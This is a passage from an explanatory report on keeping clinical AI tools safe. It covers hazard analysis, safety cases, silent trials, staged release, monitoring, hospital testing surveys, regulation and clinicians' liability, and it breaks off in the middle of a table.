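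According to the US Department of Justice, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and in some cases draft the wording. One alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids. It appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019.

Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison is observational, and doctors who saw more pain alerts may have had more patients in pain. But the objective can be called misaligned without it, because the company's admission shows that it designed the alert to increase sales.

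The software worked as its designers intended, so there was no malfunction to report. The alert looked to doctors like any other clinical advice. Investigators could read the rules and the emails about them, but a sponsor's influence on a language model might be harder to trace, particularly if it came through training. Shryock's report on drug ads shows that even openly labeled advertising can change a model's recommendations.

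### Separating the tool's effect from other changes

A comparison group can remove some of the doubt about before-and-after results. Suppose deaths fall from 1.8% to 1.2% after a hospital switches on an alert, and from 1.8% to 1.4% over the same months at a similar hospital without one. The alert can then explain only 0.2 of the 0.6 percentage points, assuming the two hospitals would otherwise have changed equally. The 2026 sepsis study could not make this correction because it compared one health system with its own past. A health system that already plans to introduce an alert could learn much more from the rollout by switching the alert on in a few wards at a time, in random order.

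To test for deskilling, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Until researchers run such trials, the Polish result doesn't prove that AI made any doctor worse, but it is a good reason for clinics to check how their doctors perform without AI.

One well-investigated incident report can establish that a tool is capable of causing a particular harm, which is reason enough for other hospitals to look for the same fault. A lack of reports at a hospital does not show that its tool is safe, because staff may never have learned that the tool was involved in a harm.

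## Assurance methods from hazard analysis to monitoring

Incident reports reveal a fault only after it has reached a patient. Manufacturers and hospitals also use methods to find faults earlier and limit the damage from those they miss, which engineers call assurance. Several of these methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no single method covers all three risks.

| Method | Misaligned objective | Demographic bias | Poor teamwork |
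|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety case | If the team questions the target | If the team lists it as a hazard | Can predict it, but not measure it |
| Local validation | Only if the hospital picks its own outcome | Only if results are split by group | No |
| Subgroup audit | Sometimes, as with the cost-based care program | Yes, with enough patients | Only if it covers clinicians' final decisions |
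| Silent trial | Only if the hospital picks its own outcome | Yes, with enough patients | No |
| Usability testing | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Staged release | Rarely | Rarely, because early groups are small | Yes |
| Monitoring | Only if it tracks patients' health | If results are split by group | Partly, through how staff respond |
| Incident reports | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

The evidence for these methods mostly concerns whether they find faults. No trial seems to have compared patient harm in hospitals that use the methods with patient harm in hospitals that do not.

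### Hazard analysis and the safety case

A hazard is a potential source of harm. To find hazards, clinicians, engineers and safety specialists map the steps of care that involve a tool and apply the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each step. For the image reader that checks Mrs. Dunne's scan, "omission" could mean missing a clot, "commission" reporting a clot that isn't there, and "late" delivering a result after the radiologist has signed the report. The team estimates how likely and how severe each hazard is, adds controls, then estimates the risk again.

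*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) lists eight hazards in one English hospital's use of Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in biopsy images. One possible cause of a hazard was that a result could be matched to the wrong patient. To hide patients' identities from the software, the hospital's computer systems removed them from each image and matched the results to patients afterward. Testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because it arose in the hospital's systems. As a control, pathologists open the results through a link unique to each patient.

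The controls for seven of the eight hazards included an instruction that the pathologist should make the final decision. This protects patients only if pathologists notice the software's mistakes, and the experiments on automation bias are a good reason to test whether they do.

A safety case turns the analysis into an argument that other people can check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the image reader, a hospital might claim that moving some scans up the queue does not dangerously delay the others. Its argument could be that a radiologist still reads every scan within an hour, and its evidence would be the recorded reading times. Unlike a checklist, the safety case would also explain why an hour is soon enough. The scope might be adult scans from the hospital's two current scanners, so the hospital would have to extend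 the case if it bought a third.

### AMLAS and the NHS standards

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case alongside the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The right-hand column applies them to the hypothetical pressure-sore camera.

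| Stage | What the team does | Pressure-sore camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the tool's role, setting and hazards | Nurses photograph skin at the bedside; a missed sore goes untreated |
| 2. Requirements | Turns each safety need into a measurable target | Miss at most 5% of early sores on any skin tone |
| 3. Data | Shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough photographs of dark skin, labeled by experts |
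| 4. Learning | Justifies the choice of model | Reasons for the balance between missed sores and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on new and difficult cases | Dim light, blurred photographs |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the real system and plans its monitoring | The hospital's own cameras |

Stage 2 matters most for demographic bias. Suppose the team had required only that the camera miss at most 5% of sores overall. If it misses 4% on light skin and 8% on dark skin, and nine in ten patients have light skin, it misses 4.4% overall and passes. A misaligned objective can pass in the same way. The follow-up score would meet a requirement about returns to the same hospital. The team would notice the mismatch only by comparing that requirement with the hazard (a patient falls ill again and nobody calls), and AMLAS requires the team to write down how the two are linked.

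Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace as some evidence that teams can apply it, and say they are still evaluating its effectiveness. They list open questions, including how to set precise safety targets and how to keep the evidence valid after release. They built AMLAS mainly for models trained on labeled examples, not for language models, so it does not yet suit the software that writes notes and summaries. It covers only the learned component, whereas *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety argument for the whole system around that component.

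In England, two NHS standards apply the same ideas to health software in general. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organizations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions (4.2 and 3.2) to 2018. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, document that work and appoint a clinical safety officer. To show compliance, they produce a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* says the log must follow each hazard from detection to monitoring. DCB0160 requires the hospital to have its own safety case, which makes sense because the manufacturer cannot know how each hospital will connect and use the product.

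Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that the standards suit predictable software with fixed logic. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so a log entry of "tested and passed" means little without the number of runs. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) partly addresses this by telling manufacturers who use AMLAS to write requirements for automation bias, data drift and bias against patient groups. Participants in NHS England's 11 focus groups in 2025 also named AI governance as a gap and thought compliance checks were too weak, but they wanted the standards to stay mandatory and found no suitable replacement. The consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026.

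### The safety case for the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the most reward. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 groups, and suggests a dose of each treatment.

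The original reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not. Survival is a much better target than cost, but this reward is given only once, long after the doses. If a patient survives a dangerous dose, that dose is rewarded along with the rest of the treatment.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Experts do not agree on a single correct dose for sepsis, so the team defined four actions that would probably be wrong and counted how often doctors had taken them across 984,269 recorded decision points.

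| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Doctors took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

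The AI Clinician recommended the hazardous action significantly less often than doctors did for three of the hazards. For the third hazard in the table, the difference could have been due to chance.

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a decision matched one of the four hazards, and retrained the system. They chose 30 by trial and error.

| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
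|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasize that the retrained version made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than doctors. But it still made nearly 19,000 of them, only about 6% fewer than the original. Perhaps the penalty worked poorly because each of the 750 groups can include patients with different blood pressures. A fixed rule outside the model could catch every case, since the hazards are defined by recorded measurements and doses. The rule should hand the decision to a doctor instead of substituting another dose, because a few patients need unusual treatment. For example, some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure.

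Such exceptions also weaken the comparison with doctors, because a system can make fewer "hazardous" decisions without being safer. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps deliberately. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

The team reports that retraining hardly reduced performance. The retrained system's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. These figures are estimates of reward, calculated from the records of doctors who often chose other doses, and do not show how many patients would have lived. The retrained system's figure also includes the new penalties. The four hazards concern only too much or too little treatment, so the exercise did not test whether the system treats some groups of patients worse. The case mainly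 provides evidence that a hazard analysis can find specific dangerous recommendations and that changing the reward can reduce them somewhat.

### Testing unsafe advice on doctors

A safety case that relies on doctors to stop bad advice needs evidence that they do. In usability testing, the clinicians who will use a tool work through realistic cases, some with planted errors, while researchers record what the clinicians notice and do.

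*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that members of the AI Clinician team ran with 38 intensive care doctors. Each doctor saw six simulated patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor chose doses, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, and then said whether they would stop that advice if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the advice and made two of the six recommendations unsafe.

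The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. At these rates, if 20 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 17 of those and 284 of the safe ones. Stopping safe advice may do no harm, since the doctor can fall back on their own dose, but it reduces the tool's benefit and takes time.

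Eye-tracking worked for half the doctors, who looked at unsafe advice 37% more often than safe advice. When the advice was unsafe, they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the monitor and chart to investigate. This fits the earlier finding that explanations do little to help clinicians reject bad advice.

Real conditions could be harder. The doctors had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of the advice was unsafe, so they had reason to be alert. The field has also been slow to move toward real patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

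### Local validation and subgroup audit

In local validation, a hospital runs a tool on its own recent patients, compares the output with what happened to them, and chooses a cut-off. The audits of Epic's sepsis model found problems this way, showing that hospitals needed very different cut-offs. But local validation can detect a misaligned objective only if the hospital checks the tool against an outcome that matters to patients, such as illness rather than cost.

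The hospital should also look at which mistakes the tool makes. NHS Digital warns that a high overall score can hide failures on rare conditions that barely appear in the data. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, add that AI mistakes can be less predictable than human ones and be presented with great confidence, so institutions need to examine the type of error as well as the rate.

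A subgroup audit repeats the calculation for each group of patients at the cut-off staff will use. The main difficulty is finding enough patients with the condition. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 246 of them (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). If 3% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs records on about 8,200 patients. To get as many cases from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, it needs records on about 82,000. A smaller audit can still reveal a large gap, but finding no gap in 20 cases is not evidence that the tool is fair.

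### Silent trials

Testing on old records can miss problems that appear when a tool runs on live data, such as blood results that arrive late or images in the wrong format. A silent trial, like the one Dutta and colleagues ran on Epic's sepsis model, can find these problems before clinicians see any output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in England. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

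A silent trial is also a good time to audit performance across subgroups and test deliberately difficult inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) calls for both at this stage, and its examples include scans distorted by metal implants. For tools that predict an event, the hospital should count only scores produced before staff suspected the event. That check exposed the label leakage in Epic's first sepsis model.

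*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that a silent trial cannot directly show whether a tool saves pathologists time. It also cannot measure automation bias or alert fatigue, because nobody sees the tool's advice. A successful silent trial is therefore a reason to start testing the tool with clinicians, but not to release it everywhere.

Hospitals also need to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output might save a patient like the young adult who died in Penda's first study. A doctor outside the patient's team could review urgent disagreements each day and warn the team if necessary. The warnings would slightly disturb the test, but the hospital could record those cases separately.

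### Staged release

In a staged release, a hospital or company uses a tool on more patients or gives it more independence only after it has performed well at the previous stage. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed the release of the Paige Prostate software at three English hospitals. Pathologists first worked without it. After a pilot, they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the software's output, and in the final stage they could see the output from the start.

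In the middle stage, which included 386 patients, seeing the software's output led pathologists to change 21 diagnoses or cancer grades (5.4%), and five of these changes could have affected treatment. By the end of the study, all eight pathologists surveyed were confident that when the software found nothing suspicious, the biopsy would be benign in most cases. The middle stage gave a reason for caution, because only 77% to 83% of such results matched the final diagnosis, although most of the mismatches were borderline findings rather than definite cancers.

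Utah is giving an AI more independence in stages. In a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm it can do at any stage.

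The first two stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. By the 3/<i>n</i> rule used for the Penda trial, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% if none are found in the first 100 patients. (At that rate, the chance of seeing none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.) After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit is about 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors if the service then treated 100,000 people.

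These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they noticed only one in four, as in the MedStar simulations of AI-drafted replies, the limit after 500 patients would be 2.4%. The limits are also much higher for small groups. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin, on which some skin problems look different, and all ten prescriptions were correct, the limit on the error rate for that group would still be 26%.

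How reliably the final stage detects errors depends on the size of the weekly sample. With 20 prescriptions a week and an error rate of 0.6%, the sample would contain an error in only about one week in nine. A better sample would include extra patients from small groups and extra difficult cases. If the company substantially changes the model, the earlier results may no longer apply, so it should repeat at least some of the early checks.

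### Monitoring a tool that changes treatment

Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy over time as patients, practice or equipment change. A hospital can detect it by tracking the tool's inputs, its outputs and patient outcomes. Inputs give the earliest warning. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the recorded values will jump the same day, while a rise in missed cases might take months to detect.

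Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that hospitals define safety measures and thresholds before release and decide what to do when a tool crosses one. There is some evidence that monitoring a tool after release finds new problems. Paterson and colleagues report that experience with the prostate software revealed hazards its designers had not identified, such as the software correctly reporting cancer but marking only part of the tumor.

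Accuracy is a poor measure to monitor on its own because a model can score worse after helping patients, as with the cancer survival forecasts. The invented deterioration score gave 135 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 40 were correct, and missed ten patients who deteriorated. If nurses responded to the alerts and prevented 20 of the 40 deteriorations, only 20 of the 135 alerts would be recorded as correct, and positive predictive value would appear to fall from 30% to 15%. Sensitivity would appear to fall from 80% to 67%, because 20 of the 30 patients who still deteriorated had an alert. A hospital that had decided to switch the score off if positive predictive value fell below 20% would withdraw it even though it had helped 20 patients.

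The opposite mistake is also possible, since a self-fulfilling forecast can become more accurate by harming patients. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues for judging clinical AI by its effect on patients' outcomes, not just by its predictions. For the deterioration score, a hospital could track how often nurses respond, what treatment follows, and how many patients deteriorate in total. Introducing the score ward by ward in random order allows a fair comparison only until every ward has it. After that, the hospital would need to withhold some alerts at random to measure the effect again, which is easier to justify for low-risk alerts than for warnings of cardiac arrest.

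### Incident reports and shutdown plans

Staff often do not know that AI contributed to an incident, so a hospital's reporting system has to help them recognize when it did. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health, a North Carolina health system, added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone flags a report, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. Duke also records near misses and complaints that do not count as safety events, and tracks how often problems occur with each tool.

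This design should speed up investigations, but Joyce and colleagues give no figures on whether it finds more problems or prevents harm. It also depends on somebody suspecting that AI was involved. If the hospital automatically stored each tool's version, its output and the clinician's response, investigators could check for AI involvement in any serious incident, even if the reporter had not flagged it.

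A shutdown plan states in advance what will make the hospital pause a tool, who can do it, and how staff will work without it. Otherwise, the decision falls to people who may have spent months promoting the tool. Suppose the hospital's rule is to pause a tool if a second serious error occurs within 500 patients. If the true error rate is 1%, the rule will trigger 96% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, it will still trigger 9% of the time. The hospital can adjust the rule according to whether an unnecessary pause or a missed danger would be worse.

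Joyce and colleagues also recommend preparing a substitute workflow. If a note-writing tool is switched off, doctors can go back to typing. But if AI has allowed a screening program to replace one of its two readers, as in the MASAI trial, switching it off means finding many more hours of radiologists' time at short notice. Staff also need to keep practicing the task without AI so they can take it over again.

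### Cost, paperwork and secrecy

These methods take time that hospitals may not have. One of the three hospitals in Browning and colleagues' study abandoned, after 11 cases, the stage in which pathologists diagnosed first, because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long. The usual response is to match the effort to the risk. Joyce and colleagues suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough for low-risk tools. Bryan Health, a US health system, first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review by all five of its specialist groups. This sorting saves work, but a record-summarizing tool that seems low-risk can still leave out a patient's kidney disease.

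Small hospitals also see too few patients for a precise local validation or subgroup audit, but they can pool results. The American College of Radiology collects data on some AI tools from participating organizations, reports back to each one, and can spot trends sooner than any of them could alone. Pooled data will not reveal a fault in one hospital's workflow or in the tool's connection to its systems, but the hospital can check those with a short silent trial and a few clinicians.

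A more basic criticism is that safety cases can create false confidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the complaint that an adequate case is very hard to write or review effectively. A team that wants to release a tool can easily collect evidence in the tool's favor, and a long document may discourage anyone from looking for what is missing. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, if possible, separate teams with no shared members carry out and oversee a release. It would also help if the safety case stated which results would prove it wrong. For example, the claim about the image reader would fail if any scan waited more than an hour, which a hospital can check every day.

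Vendors often keep the details of their products secret. A hospital can still measure a model's accuracy without them. The audit of Epic's sepsis model used only the model's scores and patients' records. But a hospital can't tell from the output alone whether a model uses antibiotic orders as an input or treats cost as a measure of illness. It can ask the vendor for the training label, the inputs, a description of the patients in the training data and the known failures without asking for the code. Joyce and colleagues also want vendors to disclose updates that may affect safety, because a hospital that doesn't know the model has changed will keep relying on tests of the old version.

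## Rules, responsibility and what hospitals do

Most of these assurance methods are voluntary in the United States, so patients' protection depends largely on what each hospital decides to do. The main evidence on what hospitals do comes from a yearly American Hospital Association survey, in which hospitals report how many of their predictive models they have tested on their own patients' data.

### How many hospitals test their models

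Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey answers in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Chang and colleagues used that survey and the next one, and separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

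| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few after launch | Not asked | 79% |

Nong and colleagues' figure of 44% matches the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias. Counting hospitals that tested any of their models would give 73% for the same year. Hardly any more hospitals tested for bias in 2024 than in 2023, but those that did tested a larger share of their models.

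In 2024, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for bias, and 15% did so for accuracy, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If the percentages share a denominator, only about 5% of hospitals said they tested no models for bias, compared with the 21% that did not know.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers a slightly wider group, including hospitals whose models run outside the electronic record. In 2024, 47% of these hospitals tested most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, while 33% did none of these things for most of their models. More than a quarter of that 33% were already using generative AI, which is harder to test because a note or summary has no single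 correct version.

The 2025 survey results that Richwine and colleagues published cover adoption but not testing. They show that 12% of hospitals used generative AI without any predictive AI. Before they bought software that writes notes, these hospitals may never have needed a process for testing models.

Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models were more likely to test models locally, according to Healthcare Dive. Nong called this a growing digital divide that could threaten patient safety. The danger is smaller for predictive AI because 37% of independent hospitals used it in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems.

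The true rates of testing are probably lower than the survey suggests. Hospitals reported on themselves, nobody checked their answers, and only 51% responded in 2024. The analysts gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, but this would not correct the results if more careful hospitals were also more likely to respond. If the hospitals that did not respond were half as likely as the others to test most of their models for bias, the national figure would be about 43%, not 57%. The survey also counts a model as tested for bias whether the hospital carefully audited every patient group or just made a quick comparison of men and women.

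### Clinicians' role after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software goes live.

That conclusion is too strong. Many papers stop at or soon after launch, so a hospital could have a clinician committee that the paper doesn't mention. The sample is also small, and it isn't random because researchers choose which projects to write up. Even if 22% of all deployments had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about 5% of the time (0.78¹²).

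The review is consistent with the 79% of hospitals that reported monitoring, because a data team can track a model's accuracy without involving clinicians. But such a team could easily miss teamwork problems. For example, the data may show only that an alert was correct, when a nurse knows that it usually arrives after she has called the doctor.

### What the rules cover

The main rules and guidance differ in how binding they are and in which risks they address.

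| Rule or guidance | Status | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of medical devices | Binding, but exempts some decision support | Bias and poor teamwork, if the manufacturer tests for them |
| FDA plans for pre-approved changes | Optional for manufacturers | Bias, if the plan requires results by group |
| US anti-discrimination rule for decision tools | Duties began in May 2025 | Demographic bias |
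| US transparency rule for record software | Began in January 2025; regulators proposed removing it that December | Misaligned objectives and demographic bias |
| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Voluntary | Demographic bias and poor teamwork |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Demographic bias and poor teamwork |
| UK National Commission proposals | Recommendations, not law | Demographic bias and poor teamwork |

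Misaligned objectives get the least attention. Regulators usually check whether a product does what its maker says, and a tool that accurately predicts cost would pass. Buyers mostly have to decide for themselves whether cost is the right thing to predict.

### Which decision support the FDA regulates

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information about the patient or from general medical knowledge, and it must advise a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

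A program that reads CT scans counts as a medical device, while software that suggests a dose of blood thinner from a patient's kidney results and shows the guideline behind it may not. A sepsis alert is harder to classify, because a nurse may have no time to review the reasons for it.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. It had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, but now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense for a drug with one correct dose, but the software's maker will usually be the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate.

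The fourth condition requires only that a clinician be able to check the software's advice, so software can avoid federal review even if clinicians don't check it in practice. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that clinicians reliably check such advice.

Device review does not guarantee that a tool helps patients either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search can miss trials that do not name the product, and software that only sharpens an image may not need an outcome trial. Even if the search found only one in ten of the devices tested on patient outcomes,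 the true share would be about 2%. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that market authorization is not sufficient evidence that a tool is safe, fair and practical in their own setting.

A manufacturer that wants to update an authorized model can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves it, the company can make those changes without a new application. The company can then fix the model sooner when a scanner or patient population changes, but the hospital still needs to know about each update.

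### US duties on bias, transparency and governance

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* lists existing federal duties that it considers relevant to AI. They include a ban on discrimination by any organization that receives federal money, which covers nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", including simple scores and flowcharts as well as AI. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

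A search for such inputs would not have found the cost-based care program, because its algorithm did not use race. The general ban would still apply to it, but a hospital would discover the problem only by comparing patients' health across groups. The rule may also draw attention to tools that use age or sex for sound medical reasons, so hospitals need to examine what an input does before removing it.

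Another federal rule covers government-certified electronic record software. From January 2025, it required vendors to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including what it predicts, which patients' data trained it, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. Of the rules in the table, this one is the most useful for spotting a misaligned objective, because a hospital that sees that a tool predicts cost can question using it to find sick patients. In December 2025, the agency responsible proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital that wants the information would be safer requiring it in its contracts.

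The Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The guidance recommends local testing, continued monitoring, checks for bias, staff training and confidential reporting of AI safety events. HIT Consultant reports that the Joint Commission followed this in June 2026 with a certification program that covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Because certification is voluntary, hospitals that already test their models will probably be the first to seek it.

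### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside review before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them, taking automation bias into account. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk AI. The existing product safety laws continue to apply in the meantime.

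The UK also regulates some clinical AI as medical devices. Many manufacturers place their own software in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which they can register without outside review. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK device regulator (the MHRA), said some of these products may need more oversight before use. HTN also reports that, under MHRA guidance, software intended solely to transcribe or summarize conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not currently a regulated device. England's mandatory clinical safety standards still require a hospital to assess such software.

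The Commission published its recommendations in September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's plan for staged authorization to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. New models would be used under close supervision until they proved safe in practice. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, a public way to look up safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines. It treats health equity as part of safety. The recommendations were not law or government policy when published, and the government promised to respond formally at a later date.

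Under one recommendation that directly concerns teamwork, the MHRA would give manufacturers guidance on human factors, which means designing and testing a product around how people use it. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). It also said it had recently begun investigating AI note-taking in hospitals, where it considers the safety implications not fully understood.

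### The argument for a clinician in the loop

Many of these rules rely on a clinician to make the final decision. The argument is that any tool will sometimes be wrong, but a clinician reviews its output before it affects the patient. She will stop harmful outputs if she has the time to check them, the information that would reveal a mistake, the skill to recognize one and the authority to refuse.

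The clinician stops a mistake by the tool only if all four conditions hold. If each held independently for 90% of the tool's mistakes, the clinician would stop only 66% of them (0.9⁴). AHRQ also warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and an AI-written note saves her five minutes on each, or 100 minutes in total. If checking each note properly takes three minutes, she needs 60 of those minutes for checking. She won't have them if the clinic has already filled all 100 with extra appointments. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental workload, and clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing less carefully.

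Information is a harder problem because some faults cannot be seen in a single case. When a junior doctor asks a language model about Mrs. Dunne's blood thinner, he can check the answer against her kidney results and the guideline. The nurse who makes follow-up calls sees only a list of patients with high scores, and she cannot tell from it that Mrs. Dunne should be there too. However careful she is, she cannot detect a wrong label or a biased score without data on many patients, which the hospital or vendor has and she does not.

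Skill matters most when the tool is better than the person reviewing it, as Microsoft's diagnostic system was on very hard cases. A doctor might still catch a wrong blood result, but if she only had a general sense that such a system's diagnosis was wrong, she would usually be mistaken. She could also become worse at reviewing if she stops diagnosing without help.

The option to reject an AI tool's advice does not by itself give clinicians authority over how the tool is used. A junior doctor may be free to refuse the advice but expect to have to justify the refusal to a senior colleague, or the hospital may have cut the staff who would do the work without AI. Clinicians may also be able to refuse advice about one patient but have no power to turn the tool off when they see the same mistake every week.

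Clinician review can still prevent harm. In the simulated intensive care test, doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses. That is a good reason to keep the review, but a hospital should measure how many mistakes its own staff catch and plan for those they miss. Review also protects much better against an individual wrong dose than against a misaligned objective or demographic bias.

### Liability for following or refusing advice

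A clinician who misses an AI tool's mistake may be legally responsible for it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts treat an assistive tool like any other diagnostic test and hold the professional responsible for the final decision. The clinician and her hospital could face a malpractice claim if she negligently followed a flawed recommendation. As tools become accurate and common, she might also be found negligent for ignoring one.

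*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a 2026 experiment, tested how people judge these choices. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system.

| AI recommended | Doctor's response | Dose given | Followed standard care | Followed the AI |
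|---|---|---|---|---|
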